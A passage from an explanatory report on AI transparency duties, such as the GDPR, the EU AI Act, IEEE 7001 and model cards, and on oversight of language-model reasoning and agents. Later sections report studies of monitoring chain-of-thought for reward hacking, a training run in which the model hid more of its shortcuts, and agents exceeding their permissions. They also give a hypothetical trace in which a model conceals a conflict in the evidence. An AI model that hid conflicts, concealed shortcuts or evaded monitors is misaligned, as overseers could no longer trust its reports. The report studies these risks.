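| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with significant effects, including scores on which others draw strongly | Significant ones based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, even if a human decides | Refusals of credit, whether a person or a model decides |
| What the person can get | The procedure and principles applied to their data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons |
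| Position in December 2026 | In force, with amendments to the GDPR under discussion | No practical effect before December 2027 | In force |

None of the three expressly requires advice on how to get a better result, although the CJEU's judgment allows an explanation in that form.

### Does the right put the burden on the person harmed?

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to explanation is probably not the remedy people need. People harmed by a decision want somebody to put it right, but to use an explanation they have to know that an algorithm was involved, ask for the explanation, understand it, recognise what is wrong and then complain. CK did all of this over a €10 phone contract. More than five years after an Austrian court ruled in her favour, the CJEU was still settling what the agency had to tell her.

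Individual explanations are also poor at revealing patterns. Suppose a lender refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants from one neighbourhood and 500 of 1,000 from another, and all 700 refusal letters truthfully give a short time in the job as the main reason. Each letter looks reasonable, and only someone who can compare them will see the difference between the neighbourhoods. Edwards and Veale therefore favoured audits, in which an outsider tests a system's inputs and outputs without relying on complaints.

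*The Right to Explanation* (2025), a law journal article, notes that the right's effectiveness remains contested, partly because complex models are hard to explain in a way people can understand. According to the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), Article 86 does not give companies detailed instructions on how to comply. A lender could therefore settle for an explanation too vague to help anyone.

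The main reply comes from *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) by BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations that campaigned for Article 86. BEUC regards an explanation as the first step towards redress, since people cannot complain about a violation they do not know about. It also expects that having to explain decisions will lead companies to avoid criteria they would be embarrassed to disclose, but it offers no measurements of this effect.

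BEUC accepts that the right could become a formality, and proposes that companies explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. If they refused to explain a decision, they would have to give reasons promptly. If an explanation suggested a breach, the person could then complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt whether the AI Act's complaint procedure deserves to be called a legal remedy, so this step may be weak.

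Collective action could take more of the burden off individuals. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that consumer organisations have been able to bring representative actions under the AI Act since 27 July 2026. An organisation could collect refusal letters from hundreds of applicants and look for patterns that no applicant could see alone. For credit scoring, though, organisations will have little to enforce under Article 86 until the high-risk rules apply.

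The sceptics are right that a letter to each applicant cannot replace an audit, but applicants still need the letters because an audit can miss errors in individual records. An auditor who examined thousands of refusals could find the formula fair and never notice that one applicant's debt of 2,000 had been recorded as 20,000. The applicant would spot the error immediately if the lender had sent them the figure.

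## What do law and standards say each party must be told?

In the EU's AI Act, the right to an explanation comes at the end of a chain of transparency duties. Suppose the lender (the "deployer" under the Act) buys its credit-scoring system from a software company (the "provider"). The lender's website also has a chatbot, which another firm built on a general-purpose language model, a model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Under the Act, each company must give information to the next, and some of that information must also reach public authorities, the loan officer and the applicant.

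The table shows the main duties. Articles 11, 13 and 14 cover only high-risk systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Form | Goal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 | Authorities, and the independent bodies that assess some products | Technical file | Check that the system complies | Postponed |
| Article 13 | Deployers | Instructions for use | Interpret outputs and use them appropriately | Postponed |
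| Article 14 | Human reviewers | Controls and information in the system, or procedures for the deployer to set up | Understand, overrule or stop the system | Postponed |
| Article 50 | People who deal with AI or see content it made | Notices, labels and machine-readable marks | Know that AI is involved | In force |
| Article 53 | The EU's AI Office, national authorities, companies that build on a general-purpose model, and the public | Model documentation and a public summary of the training content | Supervise the model, or build on it lawfully | In force, with extra time for models released before August 2025 |

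### From the provider to the loan officer

The provider of a high-risk system must write the technical file before the system goes on sale. The file covers the system's design, data, testing and risk management in enough detail for an authority to judge whether the system complies. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. In July 2026, the European Union extended this option to somewhat larger firms through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also delayed Article 86's practical effect.

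The applicant has no right to see this file, but a public body that protects fundamental rights may get access to it. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body investigating discrimination in lending can ask the authority that supervises AI systems for the documents it needs, and that authority must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for use should allow deployers, such as the lender, to understand a system's outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, the data it needs, and the arrangements for human oversight. Where appropriate, they also report how well it performs for particular groups. For example, the lender might learn that the score is less accurate for people in their first year in a job, and could then review those applications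 more closely.

aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* notes that explanation techniques can supply some of this material. A data scientist at the software company might use SHAP to find which inputs drive the scores, and the lender would then receive the findings as a paragraph in its instructions.

Article 14 concerns what the reviewer is able to do. As far as is appropriate, the loan officer should be able to:

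- understand what the system can do and where it fails, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, overrule or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The provider can build these abilities into the system or describe measures for the lender to take. The lender must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This does not guarantee that they will catch mistakes, as the experiments on human oversight showed. Under Article 26, the lender must also tell applicants when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

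If the lender bought a general document-sorting system and turned it into a credit scorer, the lender would become the provider and take over the provider's duties. The original company would have to cooperate, and the Digital Omnibus now specifies that this can include supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A company can avoid this duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that buyers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

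### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring. The duties are due to apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they set these dates mainly because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

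The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14, but parts of them may not apply to some products. The European Commission can limit duties in the AI Act where a product law already has matching ones that give equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify those cases. Lawmakers also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules.

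A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of an AI-equipped scanner before August 2028 can also keep selling that model to private clinics without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A clinic that buys that model in 2030 may therefore receive less information than one that buys a newer design on the same day.

One duty towards staff already applies under Article 4, which originally required providers and deployers to ensure that employees who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to help employees develop it. The lender must do something to train its loan officer, but it need not guarantee that she reaches a specific level.

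### The duties already in force

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission divides the article's duties between providers and deployers. Providers must design systems such as chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must inform people about deepfakes and about the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

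Generative systems that were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* reports that companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed is adequate. A breach of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

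These notices have a narrow purpose. A customer learns that the lender's chatbot is a machine, but not how often its answers are wrong. The credit score doesn't require an Article 50 notice, because the applicant never interacts with the scoring system. For another year, the AI Act won't entitle applicants to know about that system, so they have to rely on data protection law.

Article 53 requires the developer of the language model behind the chatbot to give the chatbot firm enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet the firm's own legal duties. The developer must also keep more detailed documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. A voluntary code of practice includes one of the few official forms that mark who each item of information is for, whether the AI Office,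 national authorities or companies that build on the model.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change them. Developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission says its enforcement powers under the Act began in August 2026.

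The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models. In the lender's case, the chatbot firm must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, because it provides the finished system.

### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

The AI Act often requires "sufficient" or "appropriate" transparency without specifying how much. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from an international association of engineers, is meant to make transparency measurable. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

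In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) apply a draft of the standard to an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. The robot's makers decide separately what each stakeholder group needs.

| Group | Level | What the group receives |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual and an interactive online guide |
| Public | 1 and 2 | Lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing, signs of where its sensors are, and information about the data it stores |
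| Certifiers | 3 | A description of the system and how its makers validated it, plus a simulation |
| Accident investigators | 3 | A log of sensor readings, commands and high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Quality certification, an ethical risk assessment, evidence of ethical governance, and complete records of all three |

The makers also have to justify not going up to level 4, where the log would include the robot's reasons for each high-level decision. They consider this unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. A designer should base such choices on an assessment of the harm the system could do, so a self-driving car would usually need higher levels than a vacuum cleaner.

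The standard also contains a credit-scoring example in which loan applicants are the users. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) sets out all six user levels, and the table applies them to the applicant who scored 33.

| Level | What users receive | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | A refusal without any information |
| 1 | Accessible information about how the system generally works, with example scenarios | A web page that lists the three inputs and works through a typical approval and refusal |
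| 2 | Interactive training material | A practice version in which people score invented applicants |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done | "You scored 33 and needed 45. Your short time in the job lowered your score most." |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system does in a given situation | "If you paid off half your debt, you would score 41, which is still too low." |
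| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Guidance throughout the application, brief for most people but with the full formula for an accountant who wants it |

For credit scoring, the standard recommends levels 1 to 3. An applicant would learn why the lender refused them but could not ask what would happen if they paid off some debt, which someone hoping to reapply needs to know. The levels are generally ordered by technical difficulty, so a higher level isn't always more useful to a particular person. In the draft's version for robots, the user levels are also not cumulative, so a designer could offer the interactive guide without the manual.

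A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for one of the five groups, so the lender could qualify with a single web page. Winfield and colleagues warn that calling such a system compliant would be misleading, and they want companies to report a level for every group. The standard's definition of transparency calls for information that is honest and meaningful to the recipient, but an assessor awards a level by checking whether the required feature is present. Finding out whether applicants understand a level 3 explanation would require testing it with them.

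Winfield and colleagues also report that the drafters sometimes found it difficult to foresee why a group would want transparency, and that without a purpose it was hard to define a requirement or a way to measure compliance. Stakeholder-first design tries to solve this problem by settling the goal first. A standard that covers vacuum cleaners, chatbots and credit scores cannot settle the goal for each product, so its drafters hope other groups will write more specific versions for fields such as healthcare.

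Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 designers, developers and managers of algorithmic systems, the people who would have to apply the standard, and interviewed 22 of them. Of the 36 who answered questions about designing transparency for users, 30 agreed that it was important and 23 found it difficult. But only 10 of the 40 said they were likely to provide level 2, 3 or 5, and 14 said this of level 4.

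In the interviews, each person considered one level for either credit scoring or the moderation of online videos. Four thought the level was appropriate, 11 thought it was appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven thought it was not. One engineer could not tell whether he had met level 1, because it did not specify who the users were, what they needed to know or whether any had a disability. The standard is less testable than its drafters intended if the person building a system can't judge whether it passes.

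Eighteen of the 22 interviewees used no standards when designing the parts of a system that users see. The interviews took place in late 2021, before IEEE published this standard, so it is no surprise that it was little known at the time. The sample was small and mostly European. Schor and colleagues note that a standard is not meant to be a design manual, but they argue that its intended readers should still be able to understand what the levels mean in practice.

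### ISO/IEC standards

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) is a technical specification on explainability from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It sets out objectives for more stakeholders than IEEE 7001 does, including developers, data providers, system integrators, auditors, regulators and the people a system affects. It covers a system from its first plans to its retirement and describes explanation methods by properties such as their audience. A lender could use it to check whether it has overlooked a group or a stage, for example by not working out which explanations it must keep after it retires an old credit model.

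A related standard, ISO/IEC 12792, deals with transparency more broadly. Schor and colleagues describe an early version as a taxonomy of information that can help people identify what a system's transparency should cover. Both documents offer a shared vocabulary, which helps when a lender and its software supplier must agree on what the supplier will hand over.

Companies can follow any of these standards voluntarily, but doing so does not automatically satisfy the AI Act. Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them in its Official Journal.

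### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Developers began documenting their work before the law required it. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, intended mainly for the people who create a dataset and the people who use it to build something. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019 and intended them for a wider audience, including developers, companies choosing a model, policymakers and people affected by its results. System cards describe a whole product. The one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 covered the model's risks and the company's safety work.

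In practice, datasheets, model cards and similar tools mostly serve specialists, and Schor and colleagues observe that they tend not to target end users. A model card for the loan formula might report its error rate for people new to a job. A data scientist could use this to decide whether to retrain the model, but a refused applicant would have to find the card, understand the figure and work out whether it applied to them.

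Developers also leave much of this information out. In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model most needs the sections on limitations and evaluation.

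Xinyu Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the documentation of 7,433 datasets on the same site, also in 2024. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of the cards had every recommended section, compared with 7.9% for datasets nobody had downloaded. The section on what to consider before using the data had the least text.

There is less evidence about whether anyone reads the documents. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads of those models then rose moderately. This suggests that developers notice a card when choosing a model, but it isn't evidence that they use the model more safely.

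The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies that develop large general-purpose models on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though the two are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition included new criteria and companies. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their models.

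The index measures whether a company discloses information, so a high score doesn't show that the information helps any particular reader. But a firm that builds a chatbot on a model cannot check the model's training data for gaps if the developer reveals nothing about it. Article 53 should help, although much of the documentation will go to authorities and business customers and not count as public disclosure.

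### Do users benefit from documents they never read?

*AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024), a report on a discussion among officials, companies and academics in Singapore, lists what three groups need. Regulators need evidence that a system complies with the law, and deployers need details of the data and model. Users need to be told in plain language that AI is involved, what its risks and limits are, and how to give feedback. Critics of compliance documents argue that companies write them for regulators and leave users uninformed.

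Articles 11 and 13 of the AI Act correspond fairly closely to the first two groups' needs. Article 50 provides the notice for users, but the Act has no general equivalent for the rest. The Omnibus slightly widens this gap. A provider that decides a system on the high-risk list does not pose a significant risk must still enter it in an EU database, but no longer has to include a summary of its reasons. Authorities can still request the full assessment.

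The opposing argument is that users benefit when experts can check a system on their behalf. Chen's report compares AI to aspirin, which doctors long prescribed successfully without fully understanding how it worked. Patients needed to know the dose and precautions, but few would have gained from a chemical analysis. Aviation is a stronger example. Winfield and colleagues credit established methods of accident investigation, which use flight recorders, with helping to make commercial flying so safe, and passengers benefit from the recordings without ever hearing them.

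This works only if somebody examines the records and somebody can act on the findings. In aviation, investigators examine the records and recommend changes, which regulators can enforce. The AI Act offers less assurance. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an assessment by an independent body. The credit-scoring system's provider assesses its own compliance, and an authority might never open the file. Self-assessment can be unreliable, as it was among the students in Nahar and colleagues' experiment.

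Checks by experts are therefore a good reason to require technical files, provided that authorities have the staff to read them. But these checks cannot replace information for people who must make decisions themselves, such as a loan officer. If the instructions for use contain a warning that scores are unreliable for people who are new in a job, she needs to see it on her screen when she opens such an application.

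## Who needs to see what when the system is a language model or an agent?

The lender's credit formula does one job, so everyone who asks about it is asking about the same calculation. A language model can answer questions, summarise files and write letters, and the company that trained it may not know which of these the lender wants it to do. Liao and Vaughan point out that even a model's creators cannot fully anticipate what it will do with an input until they try it. The same request can produce different answers on different days, and a provider can release an update that changes the model's behaviour without saying what was altered.

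Liao and Vaughan distinguish between transparency about the original model, an adapted version of it, and the finished application. A test of the original model may not reveal much about an application that adds a search engine, filters or a second model, because each of these can change the result.

### Who can see what

Suppose the lender buys a writing tool that a software firm built on another company's language model. The loan officer uses it to turn an application file into a one-page memo, which her manager reads before approving large loans. Liao and Vaughan count both the writer and the reader of such a text as users who need transparency. They count the person it describes as someone the model affects.

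The software firm uses the model through an API, which sends requests to the developer's computers and returns the answers. The table shows what each party can typically see in this arrangement.

| Party | In the loan case | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | The model's internals, training data and raw reasoning | What loan officers and applicants need from the tool |
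| Application builder | The software firm | Its own instructions to the model, its test results and the developer's documentation | The model's internals, most of the training data and often the raw reasoning |
| End user | The loan officer | The file, her request and the memo | The builder's instructions, or whether an update has changed the model |
| Reader of the output | The manager | The memo | The request, and perhaps the fact that a model wrote the memo |
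| Person written about | The applicant | Nothing, unless the lender shows them the memo | That the memo exists |

Suppose the model writes in the memo that the applicant "changes jobs frequently", when the file records one change. The applicant would notice the mistake at once but never sees the memo. The loan officer could find it by rereading the file, but she uses the tool to avoid doing that. The manager may not know there is any reason to check. Labeling the memo as model-written would warn the manager, and linking each statement to the relevant page of the file would let the manager or the loan officer check it quickly. The applicant would still need the lender to disclose the memo.

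These roles can overlap. In one of Liao and Vaughan's examples, a writer tries different instructions to see which tasks a model can help with, acting as both builder and user. Product teams have also begun to employ prompt engineers to write and test such instructions.

### What people in the supply chain asked for

Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people at ten private organisations that develop or use language models. The interviewees included developers, designers, product managers, lawyers and customer service staff. The table shows some of the information they said they needed.

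| Information | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Decisions made in designing the model | 53% |
| The system's reasons for an output | 47% |
| A basic explanation of the model | 24% |
| The model's limits | 22% |
| How the organisation handles customer data | 20% |
| The fact that a model produced the output | 18% |
| A way to trace errors and outputs | 9% |
| The model's confidence in each output | 2% |

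Developers and quality assessors often wanted technical details so they could choose a model, debug it or look for possible harms. Designers and product managers wanted information they could pass on to customers. End users wanted to know who had created the model. Only 2% of all participants mentioned this, so the study must have included very few end users, and its percentages mostly describe professionals.

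Quality assessors in the study wanted to know about the customers and end users of their models so they could test for social biases, but had no access to that information from their position in the supply chain. Several participants whose organisations deployed AI did not know what harms it could cause, so they could not ask about them. Balayn and colleagues conclude that regulators cannot base transparency duties only on what stakeholders say they need.

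### One text, two audiences

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that models write out a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, because they can do only a limited amount of computation in one step. On a hard problem, a model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues from there. The trace gives developers a useful view of how the model is approaching a task, though it is not a complete record of what happens inside the model.

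In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used a second language model to check o3-mini's reasoning traces during programming tasks for reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. Reading the traces could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs, and even GPT-4o, a weaker model, could do the monitoring.

Users and engineers need different things from the model's trace. Suppose the applicant's form lists 1 year in their current job, but a letter from their employer gives 11. While writing the memo, the model produces a trace of several pages that includes "letter gives 11, form gives 1, probably a typo, use 1, don't mention". An engineer would want that line word for word because it shows the model hiding a conflict in the evidence. The loan officer needs only one sentence telling her that the two documents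 disagree.

The software developer Armin Ronacher regrets that companies usually hide these traces. But he concedes that the ones he can read, from models anyone can download, are often long and confusing, and he thinks that is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see.

### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

An accident at Google suggests why it is risky for a provider to try to serve both audiences by training the model to write traces that customers would like. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

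Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
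| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A developer who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would think the model had improved slightly, even though it was taking more shortcuts and leaving about four times as many unmentioned.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change. However, Google analysed a single small run that was not part of any model it released, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

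OpenAI has also accidentally graded its models' reasoning, and concluded that this probably made little difference to how well it could monitor them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had. *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor of the reasoning to a model's training could make the model more capable and better behaved, provided the training pressure was light. Penalising the reasoning does not always ruin it, but a developer may not be able to tell from the traces whether it has.

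Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This is also a reason to give users a separate summary. A provider can make the summary short, polite and suitable for customers without training the model to tidy up the reasoning trace, which engineers rely on as evidence.

### What users see instead

OpenAI follows this approach and shows users its models' reasoning only as a summary, "for safety", according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Its gpt-oss models are an exception because anyone can download and run them, so a software firm that uses one can read every trace. But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells builders not to show the raw trace to end users, because it may include harmful content or reveal the builder's private instructions. OpenAI recommends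 having another model summarize the trace and block harmful content, as it does in ChatGPT.

A builder who uses a model through an API depends on the API's summaries of the model's reasoning. Vercel, which offers access to many companies' models through one gateway, lets builders request a summary when they use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. With older models, builders often requested summaries and received none. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one builder wanted summaries for customers, particularly those sceptical of AI. Others in the thread reported that summaries were often missing just before the model used an outside tool, such as a database, which is when an agent's user may most want to know what it is about to do.

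The main objection to summaries is that they hide evidence from the people who rely on the answer. In the memo example, the important line is only a few words in several pages, and a summary could easily shorten it to "checked the applicant's employment history". The loan officer would then have less reason for doubt than if she had seen no reasoning. The provider also controls what the summary leaves out, and has an interest in looking reliable.

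The experiment by Palod and colleagues gives this objection some support. People accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 21 percentage points when they saw the raw trace and 13 when they saw a summary. This difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to think that summaries help people spot errors better than raw traces do.

A provider could reduce the problem by requiring summaries to mention guesses, skipped steps and conflicts in the evidence. It could test the summaries by planting such faults in traces and counting how many are reported. Independent auditors could also compare real summaries with the raw traces, which would give users some protection without requiring them to read the traces themselves.

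### Will there still be reasoning to read?

Both uses of the trace depend on models continuing to reason in readable text. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025).

The launch of GPT-6 Astra started an argument about whether OpenAI was putting people's ability to read its models' reasoning at risk. According to Hashim, an anonymous source told *The Information* that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more computation before it has to write anything down. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which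 implies that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. He did not deny that it uses the technique. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki said OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable.

Some critics worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They thought no company should give up any readable reasoning for better performance, because competitors might then give up even more.

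Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found signs that the problem will grow. Their two indirect measures were how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. The first ability improved with better-trained base models and some changes in architecture, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could improve the second. They call both measures imperfect but conclude that as models become more intelligent, monitoring them through their reasoning will become harder.

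Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which recommended that developers assess and report how well they can monitor their models. Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models turns this into a report to the AI Office. The loan officer won't receive that report and would learn little from a measure of monitorability. But if models write down less of their reasoning, the summaries on her screen will be based on less of it, and she may not be able to tell.

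### What makes chatbot users check an answer?

Most chatbot users see an answer with some combination of an explanation, links to sources and an expression of confidence or doubt. Each of these affects how much they rely on the answer.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that help is most useful when it lets a person verify the answer, since a source gives the user something outside the model to check the answer against.

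A citation can also make an answer look better supported than it is. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which citations increased people's trust even when the cited sources gave weak support. A memo with ten footnotes may reassure the manager even if she opens none of them. The lender could display the cited sentence from the file beside each claim, so she can compare the two without opening another document.

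In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted gaps, contradictions and made-up claims in a model's reasoning and varied how confident it sounded. Confident wording made people less likely to notice the errors, while they continued to rely on the model.

Expressions of doubt can change how much people rely on a chatbot's answers, but they help only if wrong answers are more likely to include them. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong and adds "I'm not sure" to 25 of its answers. If 15 of those 25 are wrong, a user who checks only them finds 15 of the 20 errors. If the chatbot added the phrase at random, checking those 25 answers would find about 5. Users can't tell from the wording which kind of chatbot they have, so the provider has to measure how often the answers marked as doubtful are wrong and publish the result.

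Experiments show what these cues can do when researchers control everything else, but real conversations mix several of them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examines such conversations to see when users question an answer. But conversation records show what a user typed next and seldom what the user believed or did afterwards. Someone who stops asking questions may have checked the answer elsewhere or simply accepted it.

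### What developers can see inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to give developers evidence that does not depend on what a model writes. They record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and look for patterns that correspond to concepts or steps in a calculation. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

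In March 2025, Anthropic researchers used such methods to study how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. One set of patterns estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. That explanation might help a user check the sum, but it would mislead a developer who took it as a description of how the model worked.

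Little of this research reaches users. It requires access to a model's internals, and Liao and Vaughan note that people who use a model through an API can study only its inputs and outputs. Even with that access, Anthropic's researchers needed hours to understand the patterns for a prompt of only tens of words, and their method captured only part of the model's computation.

Even a complete account of the model's internals would not answer most users' questions. The loan officer wants to know whether the memo matches the file, and she can check that by comparing the two. Interpretability tools are more likely to help her indirectly, if the developer uses them to find a fault and then fixes it or warns the software firm.

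### Approving, interrupting and undoing an agent's actions

An agent carries out tasks by taking actions as well as writing text. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, includes examples such as filling in forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. Few users would watch an agent for that long, but at that score it will still get many tasks wrong.

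Suppose the loan officer's agent compares each application with its supporting documents, corrects the customer record and emails the applicant. An engineer needs a log of everything the agent does. If the agent enters the wrong number of years for 300 applicants, the log lets the engineer find the first mistake, see which version of the model was running and repeat the steps. The loan officer, by contrast, decides about one applicant at a time.

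| Decision | What the engineer's log records | What the loan officer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve an action | The command, its inputs, the model version and the agent's permissions | What will change, for whom, on what evidence, and whether she can reverse it |
| Interrupt the agent | Every step with its time, including errors and repeated attempts | What the agent is doing now, whether it has departed from her request, and what stopping would leave unfinished |
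| Undo an action | The contents of each record before and after | A list of changes in ordinary language, with a way to reverse each one and a note of any that are permanent |

A prompt based on the log might ask her to approve "update_record, field emp_years, value 11". A more useful one would read:

> Do you want to change this applicant's time in the job from 1 year to 11, based on the employer's letter? The score would rise from 33 to 83, enough for a loan. You can reverse this change later.

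She can check this against the letter in a few seconds. The log should contain both versions, so that an engineer can later see what she approved and what the agent did. OpenAI's guidance for gpt-oss mentions the related problem that a model can use tools in the middle of its reasoning. A builder who hides the whole trace must therefore display the actions separately.

Even clear prompts fail if there are too many of them. Suppose the agent takes eight actions on each of 60 applications a day and asks the officer to approve every action. At ten seconds each, the 480 prompts would take 80 minutes, and she would be strongly tempted to click "yes" without reading. If the agent asked only before sending each email, which she can't take back, there would be 60 prompts, and she could spend 80 seconds on each in the same total time. The agent could make the other changes in a draft copy of the record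 for her to review once.

Anthropic's figures on its coding agent, from February 2026, show that people stop approving individual actions. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, which makes a readable progress display and a working stop button more important.

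These users were mostly programmers, who can often read an agent's commands and restore an earlier version of their code. The loan officer may not be able to do either. The figures also do not show how many harmful actions either group caught. The lender could test how well the loan officer catches them by planting a few wrong changes among the agent's real requests and counting how many she rejects, as it could with wrongly scored applications.

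Better-behaved agents reduce the need for some of these checks. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra never did. But an agent can stay within its permissions and still misread an employer's letter, and the loan officer can check its reading against the letter in front of her.

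## Can one system explain itself differently to each audience?

A data scientist, a loan officer and an applicant need different information about the same loan refusal. If the lender produces their explanations separately, with different tools, the explanations may conflict. Researchers have proposed three ways to avoid writing each explanation from scratch. The first is a layered explanation, which starts everyone with a short account and lets them open more detail. The second is a shared record, a single body of evidence that an organisation maintains and draws every explanation from. The third is to have a language model rewrite technical output for a particular audience.

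### Layers that people can open

Preece and colleagues suggested packing the information for all stakeholders into one "explanation object", from which each person takes what they need. It has three linked layers, which they illustrate with a system that identifies wildlife in photographs:

- Traceability, mainly for developers and theorists, connects the explanation to the model's internal workings. When the system labels a photograph "gorilla", a map shows which parts of the image mattered most.
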